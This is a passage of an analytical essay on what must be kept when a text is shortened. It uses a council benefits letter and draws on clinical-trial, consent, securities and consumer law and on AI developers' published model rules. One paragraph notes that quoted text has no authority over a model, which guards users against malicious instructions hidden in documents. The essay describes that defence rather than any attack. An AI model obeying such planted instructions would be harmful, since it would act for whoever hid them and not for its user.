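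Some of the editors' changes made the text more specific. The draft mentioned "special machines" at polling places, and the editors disliked "special" because it reminded them of euphemisms for their disability. They asked what was different about the machines and changed the phrase to "counting machines", which is just as short and describes what the machines do. The editors also had the glossary moved from the end to the beginning because they wanted to learn the words before they needed them.

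Gross warns that admitting confusion can feel dangerous to people with intellectual disabilities, because others have used it as a reason to take away their right to vote or place them under guardianship. So a producer who hears no complaints can't assume the text is clear or complete.

Readers also can't ask for something they don't know exists. The women in Bristol knew there was more than one way to feed a baby, so they noticed the gap. A tenant who has never heard of a review wouldn't notice that units C and D were missing. To find out whether the cut was acceptable, the council would have to show tenants the units it removed and ask whether they would have wanted them.

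## Legal rules on what may not be left out

Plain-language writers are advised to keep what readers need, but they mostly have to work out for themselves what that is. In some fields, omissions can do enough harm that lawmakers have set rules. Some laws list what a document must contain. Others set a test that someone must apply to each document, such as whether a reasonable person would want to know a fact.

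### The list for clinical trials

A company or university that runs a clinical trial in the EU (the sponsor) must provide a summary of the results that laypeople can understand. The European Commission cites Article 37 of the Clinical Trials Regulation (536/2014) as the source of this duty. According to *Plain language summaries of clinical trial results* (Chamberlain James, 2024), the duty took effect in January 2022, when the EU's trial database opened.

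Annex V of the regulation, *Content of the Summary of the Results of the Clinical Trial*, lists ten things the summary must contain:

1. the trial's title and identification numbers
2. the sponsor's name and contact details
3. where, when and why the trial took place, and its main objectives
4. who took part, with numbers, ages and genders, and the criteria for including or excluding people
5. the medicines tested
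6. the adverse reactions and how often they occurred
7. the overall results
8. comments on the outcome
9. whether the sponsor plans follow-up trials
10. where to find more information

Item 6 requires the summary to describe side effects and give their frequency, so a sponsor with good results can't leave them out. "Some people felt sick" isn't enough, because it describes a reaction without saying how often it occurred. Similarly, a rule that the review in the council letter must be kept needs to require the deadline too.

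Other items are much looser. In *Clinical trial results* (2015), the European Patients' Forum, an umbrella body for patient groups, objected that Annex V is only a list and doesn't specify how, or in how much detail, to present each element. For example, "overall results" could be one sentence or three pages. The EU's *Good Lay Summary Practice* covers some of this. ECRIN's *Summaries of clinical trial results for laypersons* (2017) describes it as guidance on planning, writing, translating and distributing the summaries so that people get balanced information about benefits and risks.

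The list also requires details that few patients will use, such as the protocol number. No item explicitly covers why a trial stopped early, which participants would surely want to know. A sponsor could explain this under "comments on the outcome", but a summary that left it out could still appear to cover all ten items.

### Key information in consent forms

The US rule on consent to research combines a list of required items with a general standard. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR § 46.116* (2019) lists nine basic elements of consent, including the foreseeable risks, any alternative treatments and a statement that taking part is voluntary. Nine more apply "when appropriate". Researchers must also give people the information that "a reasonable person would want to have" to decide whether to take part. The form must begin with a "concise and focused" presentation of the key information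 most likely to help people understand why they might or might not want to join.

Researchers write the consent form, and an institutional review board, the committee that oversees the ethics of research, reviews it. For some studies, such as those with minimal risk that would otherwise be impracticable, the board may let researchers leave out elements from the two lists or waive consent altogether. But if researchers ask for consent, the board can't excuse them from the reasonable-person test or the key-information requirement.

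The rule does not list what counts as key information. PRIM&R, an American organisation for research ethics professionals, points out that the answer varies with the study's design, the disease, the people taking part and possibly the local setting. The US health department (HHS) and the Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on this in March 2024, which was still a draft in July 2026. The draft recommends putting the most common and most serious risks on the first page if possible, instead of every foreseeable risk. It also suggests eight questions for finding other key information, such as whether taking part would affect driving or exposure to the sun, but warns against using them as a checklist.

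A consent form can cover every item on a list and still leave out something important. The draft gives the example of gene therapy studies in which participants may shed a virus, which could put other people at risk. The list of basic elements covers risks to the participant, so a form could satisfy that item without mentioning the participant's family. The draft suggests that researchers may want to put such a risk in the key information. A reasonable person with a baby at home would want to know about it. UK doctors have had a comparable duty to tell patients about material risks since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015).

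### What a reasonable investor would consider important

US securities law has one of the most developed tests of a fact's importance, because shareholders regularly sue companies over omissions. Lawyers call a fact "material" if it is important enough that omitting it can break the law. The leading definition comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976).

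In 1969, National Industries owned 34% of TSC Industries and proposed to take over all of TSC's assets in exchange for National's securities. The two companies sent shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. A TSC shareholder sued because the statement omitted several facts, including that National's president was also chairman of TSC's board.

A lower court had defined material facts as everything a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this definition was too broad, because managers afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", making it harder to decide how to vote. It instead required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder "would" consider the fact important to the vote. A fact meets this standard if a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total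 mix" of available information, even if it would not have changed the vote.

The difference between "might" and "would" also matters in an instruction to shorten a text. Every unit of the council letter might matter to some tenant, so a model told to keep whatever might matter would have to keep all 88 words.

The idea of a total mix helps explain how the court treated the claim about the chairman, because the importance of one fact depended on which others were present. The statement already disclosed National's 34% stake, the five National nominees among TSC's ten directors, and the jobs those nominees held at National. With those facts disclosed, the court wouldn't hold that the chairmanship was obviously important. But it said that leaving out the stake and the five nominees would have made the statement misleading, whether or not National actually controlled TSC.

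A jury, or a judge sitting without one, normally applies the test. A judge can settle the question without a trial only if reasonable people couldn't disagree about the answer.

### Weighing probability against magnitude

Some facts concern events that may never happen. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the manufacturer Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks. It later agreed to a merger, and shareholders who had sold their shares in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks aren't material until the companies agree on the deal's price and structure.

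The Supreme Court rejected that cut-off. Whether an uncertain event is material depends on both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. Board resolutions and instructions to bankers are evidence of how likely a merger is. The size of the companies and the likely premium over the share price indicate how large its effect would be. A fairly unlikely merger can therefore be material if it would transform the company.

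Supporters of the cut-off also argued that news of tentative talks could mislead investors into false optimism. The court quoted an earlier judge's reply that this "assumes that investors are nitwits", and held that Congress had chosen disclosure over the paternalistic withholding of accurate information. Writers who simplify a text sometimes drop an uncertain point for a similar reason, to avoid confusing people. A 44-word text has little room to explain the uncertainty, so the court's answer is harder to apply there.

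The same reasoning is a better way to judge the letter's 14-day rule (D) than counting how many writers keep it. Suppose the tenant's old rate was £104 a week, a review takes six weeks, and one tenant in ten has grounds to ask for one. A tenant with grounds gains £20 a week for six weeks, or £120, by asking in time. Multiplying by the one-in-ten probability gives an average of £12 per letter. The court called for a balance and did not prescribe multiplication, but both methods take the size of the loss into account when ranking, which the Pyramid count and Peyrard's formula did not.

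The Supreme Court rejected another simple cut-off in 2011. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test For Federal Securities Law Claims* (2011) explains that a drug manufacturer had argued that materiality should depend on whether reports showed a statistically significant increase in harm from its product. A model told to keep only statistically significant findings would apply much the same rule and could drop an early warning that a reasonable reader would want.

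### Misleading omissions in consumer law

Article 7 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) prohibits businesses from leaving out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to lead that consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts as an omission. National courts and consumer authorities apply the rule.

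For advertisements that give a product's features and price, the article lists information that always counts as material unless the context already makes it clear. The list includes any right to cancel and the full price, including taxes. A shop that advertises a price without tax can't argue that the tax was immaterial, but it can still argue that the omission was unlikely to change the average customer's decision.

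Article 7 requires more of a complainant than *TSC* does on one point, because the omission must be likely to change a decision. This resembles Hsu and Tan's decision-based approach and has a similar weakness. If most tenants never ask for a review, a council could argue that leaving out the right to a review changes nothing for the average tenant. Under the American test in *TSC*, the right would still count if a reasonable tenant would consider it important when deciding what to do.

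Under Article 7, courts also take into account any limits the medium places on space or time, and anything the business did to provide the information elsewhere. A text message can therefore contain less than a brochure, especially if it links to the rest.

### Silence and half-truths

A text can leave out a fact by never raising the subject, or by making a true statement that is misleading without that fact. The U.S. Supreme Court based its decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) on this difference.

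A subsidiary of Macquarie stored fuel oil, including a type that contained close to 3% sulphur. In 2016, the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the high-sulphur oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%.

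The financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, requires companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their income. Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that failing to do so was enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits misleading statements in securities trading. The court unanimously disagreed. The rule forbids leaving out facts necessary to keep "statements made" from being misleading, so an investor has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

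The court called complete silence a "pure omission" and a true but misleadingly incomplete statement a "half-truth". A child who eats a whole cake and doesn't mention it commits a pure omission. If he tells his parents only that he had dessert, he tells a half-truth. The court also gave an older example of a half-truth, in which a seller tells a buyer about two possible new roads near a property but not about a third that might run through it.

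Companies must still follow the disclosure rules after the decision, and the SEC can enforce them. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 also makes companies liable if they leave a required fact out of a registration statement, the document they file before offering securities to the public. This liability applies only if someone has already specified what the document must contain.

Shortening a text easily produces half-truths, because the quickest way to save words is often to cut a claim's conditions. "The old rate continues until the review ends" is a half-truth without the 14-day condition. The version of the letter with units A, D, F and the vague form of C is even closer to the seller's two roads, because every sentence is true but it gives only one of the two deadlines.

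The version based on the council's weights (A, B, F and G) never mentions a review. This may not be a pure omission, because the court limited that term to silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning. A tenant may assume that an official letter covers everything they can do about a decision. If the letter explains the new payment, the reason and the tenant's duties but doesn't mention reviews, the tenant could conclude that there aren't any. Readers probably make the same assumption about most summaries, since they expect a summary to include the main points.

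### Applying a list and a test to the council letter

None of these laws would govern the council letter, but the housing officer could borrow either method. One would be a council list requiring every decision letter to give the decision, the reason, the right to a review with its deadline, and a telephone number. The other would be to adapt the test from *TSC* and keep each unit that a reasonable tenant would probably consider important in deciding whether and when to ask for a review.

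| Unit | Words | On the council's list | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: new payment | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| B: reason | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| C: right to a review within one month | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| D: old rate continues if asked within 14 days | 14 | No | Yes |
| E: regulation | 16 | No | No |
| F: duty to report changes | 10 | No | No |
| G: recovery of overpayments | 10 | No | No |
| H: telephone number | 8 | Yes | Arguable |

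Following the list gives a 38-word letter. A clerk or a simple program can check the letter against the list, and two checkers should nearly always agree. But the list omits the 14-day rule (D), perhaps because the council introduced that rule after writing the list. Adding D would bring the letter to 52 words, eight over the limit. Whoever writes a list of required content may not have a length in mind, so the list can be impossible to satisfy within a given limit.

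The test catches the 14-day rule even though nobody foresaw it. The letter has exactly 44 words if H fails, and 52 again if H passes because the tenant needs some way to ask for the review. Sensible officers could disagree about whether H passes, and a model's answer would be hard to check without making the same judgment again. The result also depends on which decision the officer has in mind. If the decision were how to avoid owing the council money next year, F and G would pass and D would probably fail.

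The Supreme Court acknowledged part of this trade-off in *Basic*. It accepted that a fixed rule is easier to follow than a standard that requires judgment, but held that treating any single fact as always decisive will include too much or too little. A standard that requires judgment, however, can leave a question unresolved for years. Almost seven years after TSC's shareholders received their statement, the Court sent the case back to the lower courts without finally deciding whether the omitted facts were material.

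The consent rule and the consumer directive therefore use both a list of content that lawmakers could predict and a test for the rest. The officer could do the same by requiring A and C in every letter, then checking each letter for anything else a reasonable tenant would need to act.

### Guidance on using AI for lay summaries

The law lists what lay summaries of clinical trials must include, and there is new guidance on using AI to write them. Edwards (2025) published the final version of the guidance in the journal *Medical Writing* on behalf of a working group from more than 15 organisations in the US and the EU, including drug companies and a patient-focused nonprofit. The group had found few guidelines on using AI for medical information, and none specifically about lay summaries. It revised the guidance after a public comment period.

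The group recommends using AI mainly for the first draft. Medical writers and health communication specialists then correct it, others check its quality and legal compliance, and the usual reviewers, including patient advocates or advisory groups, approve it. As a reason for this checking, the group cites a large collection of AI-generated lay summaries that went online in 2023 without proper human oversight and was removed after significant concerns about their accuracy.

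Several recommendations concern what a model leaves out. Summaries based only on a public trial registry may lack context, so writers should consider giving the model fuller sources, such as the study protocol, the clinical study report and tables of results. They should also use standard templates, prompt for one section at a time, and instruct the model to include necessary caveats. Writers could apply the legal list by using a template with a section for each element of Annex V.

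The longest example prompt doesn't do this. Its four headings cover what the study was about, what it found, what this means for the reader and what happens next. No heading or instruction covers side effects, although item 6 of Annex V requires them. The prompt also omits the sponsor's contact details and the number of participants. A model might include side effects under the findings anyway, and the compliance check should catch a draft that doesn't. But the prompt also specifies a "compassionate and encouraging tone", and Edwards warns elsewhere that overly positive language can mislead readers about risks.

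The guidance also describes a more advanced system in which several AI programs check one another's work. One compares the claims in the draft with the source documents. It could catch a wrong figure for how many people had headaches, but if the draft never mentions side effects, it has no claim about them to check.

Edwards also recommends telling readers how AI contributed to a summary, and quotes a sentence from the EU's AI Act that requires disclosure when AI generates text to inform the public about matters of public interest. The quotation leaves out the Act's exemption for text that a person has reviewed and for which a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. Sponsors who follow the group's advice on human review would probably qualify for the exemption. Disclosure may still be good practice, but a sponsor who relies on the quoted sentence will think the law requires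 disclosure more often than it does.

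## Whose judgment of importance should govern

Shortening the letter by what matters to the tenant and by what matters to the council produces two versions that share only the new payment. A law about what must stay can settle part of that disagreement, but most texts people shorten have no such law. Without one, at least six parties could claim the right to decide: the source's author, the requester, the intended reader, an expert in the subject, an institution or regulator, and the model's developer, whose training sets the default when nobody gives an instruction.

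### The author and the requester

Authors know why each sentence is there. The lawyer who drafted the council letter can point out that the 14-day rule (D) makes no sense without the right to a review (C). Authors also have to answer for whatever a rewrite attributes to them. When staff at the Autistic Self Advocacy Network asked a generative AI to lower the reading level of a text about autistic people's rights, it added sentences about some autistic people's rare and amazing talents. The organisation would not say this, because it believes autistic people deserve rights whether or not they have such talents.

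But an author's priorities can differ from a reader's. The lawyer probably cited the regulation (E) so that the decision would stand up to a challenge, and few tenants will use it. Authors can fairly reject a version that misstates what they wrote, but they have no special knowledge of which parts a tenant can do without.

The requester usually knows what the new text is for and takes responsibility for it. The housing officer may know, for example, that tenants keep forgetting to report changes in income and end up in debt. A tool that overruled the officer whenever it disagreed would be paternalistic and hard to use.

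A requester may gain from what the reader never learns. The council manager gave the lowest scores to the 14-day rule (2), the telephone number (3) and the right to a review (5). All three cost the council money or take up staff time when tenants use them. The new payment scored highest, followed by the duty to report changes and the warning about overpayments, which help the council avoid losing money or get it back. The manager may have scored every unit in good faith, thinking of the problems that reach the office each week, but the tenant loses just as much whatever the motive.

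Most requesters have no such conflict. Someone who shortens meeting notes for colleagues rarely benefits from what they don't know. The check can therefore be limited to asking, for each unit about to be cut, whether the requester would be better off if the reader never heard of it. For C and D the answer is yes, so someone other than the officer should approve the cut.

### The reader

The best reason to let readers decide what matters is that they live with the consequences, and ISO's priority for the primary audience also supports this. But readers can't rank information they haven't seen. If the officer asks tenants what they want to know about a change in their payment, they will probably mention the amount and the reason, but not a review they have never heard of. Showing every tenant the whole letter first would solve this but defeat the purpose of shortening it.

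The council can instead ask tenants who have read the full letter and been through a review which sentence they would least want left out. These tenants aren't typical, because the experience has taught them things a new tenant doesn't know, and they may overestimate how much the review matters to tenants whose payment is correct. Their judgment is still better evidence of a tenant's needs than a housing officer's guess.

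### Experts, and how consent law changed its answer

Doctors face the same choice when they decide which risks of a treatment to mention. For decades, British courts left the decision largely to the profession. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 English case, a doctor who didn't mention a risk was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the omission as proper. The House of Lords applied the test to warnings about risk in *Sidaway* (1985), with exceptions for patients who asked specific questions and for risks that patients so obviously needed to know about before choosing that no prudent doctor would omit them. According to the commentary *R.I.P. Sidaway*, doctors' lawyers were probably more comfortable with the ruling than patients' lawyers were.

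A good argument for letting experts decide what to leave out is that they know how likely each risk is and what follows if it happens. Unlike most tenants, a welfare lawyer knows what a tenant loses by asking for a review in the third week instead of the second.

The case that ended this approach began in 1999. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby. Diabetic women tend to have larger babies, and in a vaginal birth they face a 9% to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis unaided. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, did not mention this risk. McLellan thought a serious injury to the baby was very unlikely, and believed that women who heard about the risk would all ask for a caesarean, which she considered against their interests. Montgomery had said more than once that she was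 worried about the baby's size, but the Scottish courts found that she hadn't asked about specific risks. The baby's shoulder got stuck during the birth. He lost some or all of his oxygen supply for 12 minutes and has cerebral palsy.

The Scottish courts applied Bolam and found for the health board because its experts considered the omission reasonable. The UK Supreme Court disagreed in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Lord Kerr and Lord Reed accepted that identifying a treatment's risks takes medical expertise, but held that whether to tell the patient about them is not a purely medical question, because the patient has the right to decide which risks to run and may have non-medical reasons. They added that applying Bolam to this question protects differences between doctors that come from how much they respect their patients rather than from medical science.

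They also rejected the idea that patients can protect themselves by asking questions. The patients who know least about a risk most need to hear about it and are least able to ask. Many also feel intimidated. The same objection applies to any plan that relies on tenants to phone the council about whatever the short letter leaves out.

Doctors must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges took the second part of this test from *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), an Australian case about a patient who was already blind in one eye and risked losing the sight of the other. In the council's case, if a tenant has already phoned to say that their income hasn't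 changed, the officer should know that the reason for the cut (B) matters more to this tenant than to most.

Dr McLellan didn't mention the risk because she thought that hearing about it would change nearly every patient's decision. That reason counted against her, because a risk that would change so many decisions is evidently significant to patients. A council would make the same mistake if it left the 14-day rule out of a shortened text because too many tenants would use it.

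The outcome also depended on how the courts described the risk. The lower courts considered grave injury to the baby, which was very unlikely (about 1 in 500 for damage to the nerves of the arm, and less for brain damage or death). Kerr and Reed considered shoulder dystocia itself, which was far more likely and is an emergency for the mother too. An officer can make the lower courts' mistake by asking how many tenants win a review instead of how many would want to know they can have one.

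Kerr and Reed listed several objections to their own approach: some patients would rather trust their doctor than hear everything that could go wrong, consultations are short, doctors may practise defensively, and patients may sue more often, with less predictable results. They replied that patients can decline to discuss risks, and that professional guidance had long required much the same of doctors, though a legal duty makes hurried doctors pause. They thought that patients who understood the risks and chose for themselves might be less inclined to sue. They conceded that the law would be less predictable but thought the protection was worth it.

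The judges' reply about time doesn't carry over well to a word limit. A doctor can extend a consultation, but the officer has only 44 words. The judges also warned against bombarding patients with technical information, so they would hardly insist on all 88 words of the letter. But their test only sorts risks into those a doctor must mention and those a doctor may omit. If five units of the letter pass the test and only four fit, it gives no basis for choosing which one to drop.

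The test also leaves the doctor to decide what patients hear. The doctor has to judge in advance what this person would want to know, and a court may later disagree. This suggests dividing the work on the council letter, so that the lawyer explains what each unit does and what happens to a tenant who doesn't know it, and the officer then judges how much it matters from the tenant's position instead of the council's.

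### Institutions and regulators

An institution sees many more cases than a single officer does, so it can find out how many tenants missed the 14-day deadline last year and what happened to them as a result. A rule also binds people who are busy or uninterested, as Kerr and Reed argued about doctors.

Rules can miss important content, as the council's list of required content did when it omitted the 14-day rule. The council also lacks independence. It wrote the letter, employs the requester and would write the rule, so its list may contain the same bias as its weights. A regulator, an ombudsman or a tenants' organisation would be a better source for the few units that every letter must keep. It would know less about the individual tenant, which is a reason to keep its list short.

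### Developers and their published rules

An officer who types "shorten this to 44 words" leaves the model, and indirectly the company that trained it, to decide what matters most. Developers can reasonably reply that a model needs some default when the user doesn't specify what to prioritize. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public rules for how its models should behave, argues that written defaults make the models more predictable, and it lets users override many of those defaults.

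The objection is that one company's default then affects millions of readers who never chose it. OpenAI accepts the general point. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with. But people who agree on broad principles can still disagree about whether a telephone number matters more than a deadline. And being free to override a default doesn't help an officer who doesn't realise that the model has applied one.

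OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

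When the officer is the user, the tenant has no place in that chain of command, but the tenant's interests still matter. One of the five values in the new Spec is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The 2025 version also told models to consider what third parties would plausibly want when interpreting an instruction. These are reasons for the model to keep the review if the officer asks only for a shorter letter.

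In one example from the 2025 version, a shop tells the model not to bring up competitors' products, and the model is right to comply. By analogy, a model would probably obey an officer who clearly told it to leave the review out, unless the omission broke a law or another fixed rule that no user can override.

The source's author has even less say. Under the 2025 rules, quoted text has no authority over the model. If the lawyer wrote "do not remove the deadline" in the letter and the officer pasted it in as a quotation, the model should treat the note as information, not as an order, unless the officer told it to follow such notes. This protects users from malicious instructions hidden in documents, but an author can't rely on a note in the text to keep an essential sentence from being cut.

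The new Spec also bears on choices the officer hasn't thought about. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally, and equally against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, a model can point out that a user may regret an angry email, but it must leave the decision to the user. For the letter, this means telling the officer that the draft no longer mentions the review and letting the officer choose. A model that returns 44 words without comment has privately decided what matters, even if it decided well.

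In another example from the new Spec, someone is comparing job offers. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. A model that ranks the units of a letter by what it remembers about the officer should do the same.

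Some of OpenAI's examples require the model to leave things out. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that a model asked to email colleagues about changing restaurants should mention dietary restrictions but not the user's pregnancy, which came up in a private conversation. This omission protects the sender without harming the colleagues. The council letter is a harder case because the omission harms the person who receives it.

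OpenAI has a reason not to simply tell its models to side with whoever would be harmed. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if the models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be making moral judgments at a very broad level. That is a fair concern, but warning an officer that a letter leaves out a deadline requires much less moral judgment than refusing to write the letter.

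Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. An approach based on character may protect the tenant in cases that no rule covers, but a council reading the constitution would find it harder to predict what the model will cut. Published principles are only evidence of what a developer intends. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so a council still has to test a model on its own letters.

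### Two views of AI in plain language

Disability advocates disagree about whether AI should do this work at all. In a July 2025 statement, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network called on other organisations not to use generative AI to turn text into plain language. It had tested several models, and all of them made big mistakes that changed the meaning. It warned that a model lowering the reading level may remove ideas that readers need, and that a model can't identify which parts need more explanation from the finished text alone. It also objected that models write plain language as if it were for children.

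The statement's argument about quality is weaker now, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Its argument about authority is that people who need plain language should write it, edit it and be paid for this work, because they know from experience what makes a text accessible. Better models don't affect this argument, because even a model that made no factual errors would still leave these people out of the decision about what to keep.

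The organisation does accept software that marks difficult words and sentences, because the writer then decides what to change. But a reading-level checker can still lead the writer to delete text, as with the citation in the council letter.

In *AI Can Create Plain-Language and Easy-Read Versions of Every Written Material*, Rylin Rodgers argues that refusing to use AI would deprive disabled people of access to information now and of the chance to shape the tools. Rodgers is director of disability policy at Microsoft, whose Copilot is one of the tools the article recommends. The article responds to organisations that reject AI but does not name them, and it praises the Autistic Self Advocacy Network's guide to Easy Read.

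Rodgers's main point is that a static document gives every reader the same explanation and can't respond when somebody gets stuck. Someone reading a benefits guide with an AI tool can ask what "means-tested" means, then ask for an example, then ask how it affects their own benefit. They can do this privately and at their own pace. If that works, nobody has to settle on a single ranking of importance for all tenants. The article appeared in the magazine Impact, whose editors take a similar view in *From the Editors*. They want plain language to adapt to each person, and they also credit the self-advocates who help create it.

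A conversation lets readers ask about what they already wonder about, but it helps less with what they don't suspect. Kerr and Reed saw the same problem in relying on patients' questions. A tenant who asks "Can I do anything about this?" may get a good answer, but only if the tool has the full letter, not just the 44-word version. Rodgers also insists that people review AI drafts about rights and benefits. Nobody can review an answer that appears seconds after the question, so the benefits conversation in Rodgers's article doesn't meet that condition.

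The article comes with an Easy Read version that Rodgers generated using AI. The full article reports that some organisations have argued against using these tools for accessible communication, and that AI can be inaccurate, biased or harmful when used carelessly. The Easy Read version includes advice to watch for bias and have people review the text, along with a section on using Microsoft Copilot with sample prompts, but it leaves out the opposition and the warning about inaccuracy. There is no sign that anyone meant to hide the dispute, and a short version has to lose something. Even so, readers who rely on Easy Read get the case for AI without learning that a group of disabled people rejects it. Rodgers also works for a company that sells Copilot.

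This doesn't refute Rodgers, who could reply that disabled reviewers would have caught the gap. But Rodgers would then concede much of what the Autistic Self Advocacy Network wants. Both want disabled people to have authority over the result, but they disagree about whether a model should write the draft and whether readers should use one by themselves.

### Shortening for oneself and for other people

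A tenant who pastes a council letter into a chatbot is both the requester and the reader. She has no reason to mislead herself, and she is the one harmed if the summary leaves out something important. If she wants only the new amount, the model should give her that. Her choice is less informed than it looks, because she may not have read far enough to know about the letter's deadlines, but she still has the original and can go back to it.

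When the officer shortens the same letter for a thousand tenants, none of them has chosen what to give up. If the council sends only the short version, they can't recover the rest. The officer therefore needs a better reason for each cut than the tenant does. Many requests fall between these two cases, such as a daughter shortening the letter for her father. She probably wants what is best for him, but she may leave out the review to spare him worry, and he might have wanted to decide that himself.

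A model often can't distinguish these cases, since the tenant and the officer may type the same words. OpenAI's 2025 rules describe a similar limit when a business connects a model to its own software, because the model can't determine whether another person will read the output. When a request doesn't name the reader, it is safer to assume the text is for somebody else, because a tenant can read an unwanted sentence about reviews in a few seconds.

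### Combining several people's judgments

The simplest compromise is to add the two sets of weights together. Under this method, the best version of the council letter is A, C, F and G. It keeps the review but drops the 14-day rule, which the tenant ranked third of eight. Adding the weights also gives more influence to whoever uses more extreme scores.

A better method divides the decision among different people. An outside body or an expert chooses the few units that must stay, called the floor, and the remaining space goes to answering the questions that matter most to readers. The table shows how much of the disagreement each floor removes if the tenant or the council chooses the rest using their own weights.

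| Floor | Words left | Tenant adds | Council adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | A, C, D, H | A, B, F, G |
| A and C | 22 | D, H | F, G |
| A, C and D | 8 | H | B |

If the floor includes A, C and D, the tenant and the council disagree only about whether to add the telephone number or the reason, and either result is tolerable. But the floor then fixes 36 of the 44 words, so most of the argument is about who sets it. A floor that includes only A and C leaves more to judgment, and if the council chooses, the 14-day rule is left out. Whoever chooses what to add to the floor should therefore start from the tenant's questions. "What should I do now?" is a reason to include D, and "Whom do I contact?" is a reason to include H.

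Producing several versions avoids some of these choices. The council could send advisers a version with the regulation and tenants one without it. It could also put the reason first for tenants who have disputed their income. But somebody has to check each version separately and decide who receives which. If one tenant's version mentions the review and a neighbour's doesn't, the council has given them unequal chances to challenge a decision, so every version needs the same minimum content.

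The model can also ask before it cuts. OpenAI's 2025 rules favour stating assumptions and asking for clarification when a request is unclear, but they discourage trivial questions. They also warn that people who have to confirm every small step may start to approve everything automatically, as an officer might if asked to approve all four cuts in every letter.

It would do more good for the model to ask the officer one or two questions. From the answer to "Will tenants also receive the full letter?", the model can judge how much a deletion matters. By answering "This version leaves out the right to a review. Is that intended?", the officer takes responsibility for the cut. Because the officer answers for the council, such questions can catch an oversight but can't prevent a deliberate omission. Only a minimum set of required content that the officer has no power to change protects the tenant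 from that.

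## Giving an AI system instructions on what is essential

Once the officer has decided what the council letter must keep, they still have to tell the model. They can give only a length and leave everything else to the model, or specify what may happen to each sentence. The table lists the kinds of instruction from loosest to tightest.

| The officer specifies | Example for the council letter | How to check the result |
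|---|---|---|
| A length | At most 44 words | Count the words |
| A reader and purpose | For a tenant deciding whether to challenge the new payment | Ask tenants, or someone who knows their situation |
| Questions to answer | "Can I challenge this, and by when?" | Try to answer each question from the new text alone |
| Kinds of content | Keep all amounts, rights, deadlines, warnings and exceptions | List every instance in the source and look for each one |
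| Named units | Keep A, C and D | Look for each unit and its details |
| Permissions for each unit | Keep C word for word, ask before dropping F | Compare the wording, and check that the model asked |

The tighter instructions leave less to the model, but the officer has to know the letter well enough to write them.

### A length

A prompt that specifies only a length leaves the model to rank the content by importance, and even a detailed prompt leaves much unspecified. Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025), in *An Architectural Advantage of the Instruction-Tuned LLM in Containing the Readability-Accuracy Tension*, gave two models the same instructions for simplifying medical abstracts. One kept about 65% of the source's vocabulary and the other 43%, compared with 58% for human experts.

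*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) recommends stating a length limit as a number, an upper bound such as "under X words", or a very small number of sentences. In *LIFEBench* (2025), most of the 26 models tested followed short length limits reasonably well but did much worse beyond a certain length. Models should therefore be able to keep to an upper limit of 44 words.

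A program, rather than an LLM judge, should count the words in a summary. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) had models summarise groups of documents in 100 words, and an LLM judge gave the highest score to the model that exceeded the limit most often.

### A reader and a purpose

Naming the reader and the purpose gives the model a basis for choosing what to keep. The model still has to infer what that reader needs, and it may infer incorrectly.

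Telling an AI system what reading level to aim for is a poor substitute for telling it who the reader is. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to simplify texts to a chosen level on the European scale for language learners. The model reached the target level in 45 of 60 cases. Texts simplified to lower levels were shorter and less similar in meaning to the source, so asking for a lower level is partly asking the system to cut content.

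Officers may also give an AI system two aims that conflict, such as precise figures and plain language. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing roles with equal authority. When one role was quantitative and the other plain-spoken, 22% of the answers followed only the plain-spoken role and almost none followed only the quantitative one. Even answers that seemed to compromise often leaned towards plain language. An officer who wants both should state that the figures come first.

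### Questions the text must answer

Three questions would cover most of what a tenant needs from the letter: "How much will I get, and from when?", "Can I challenge this, and by when?" and "What happens to my payment while I wait?" The answers are in units A, C and D.

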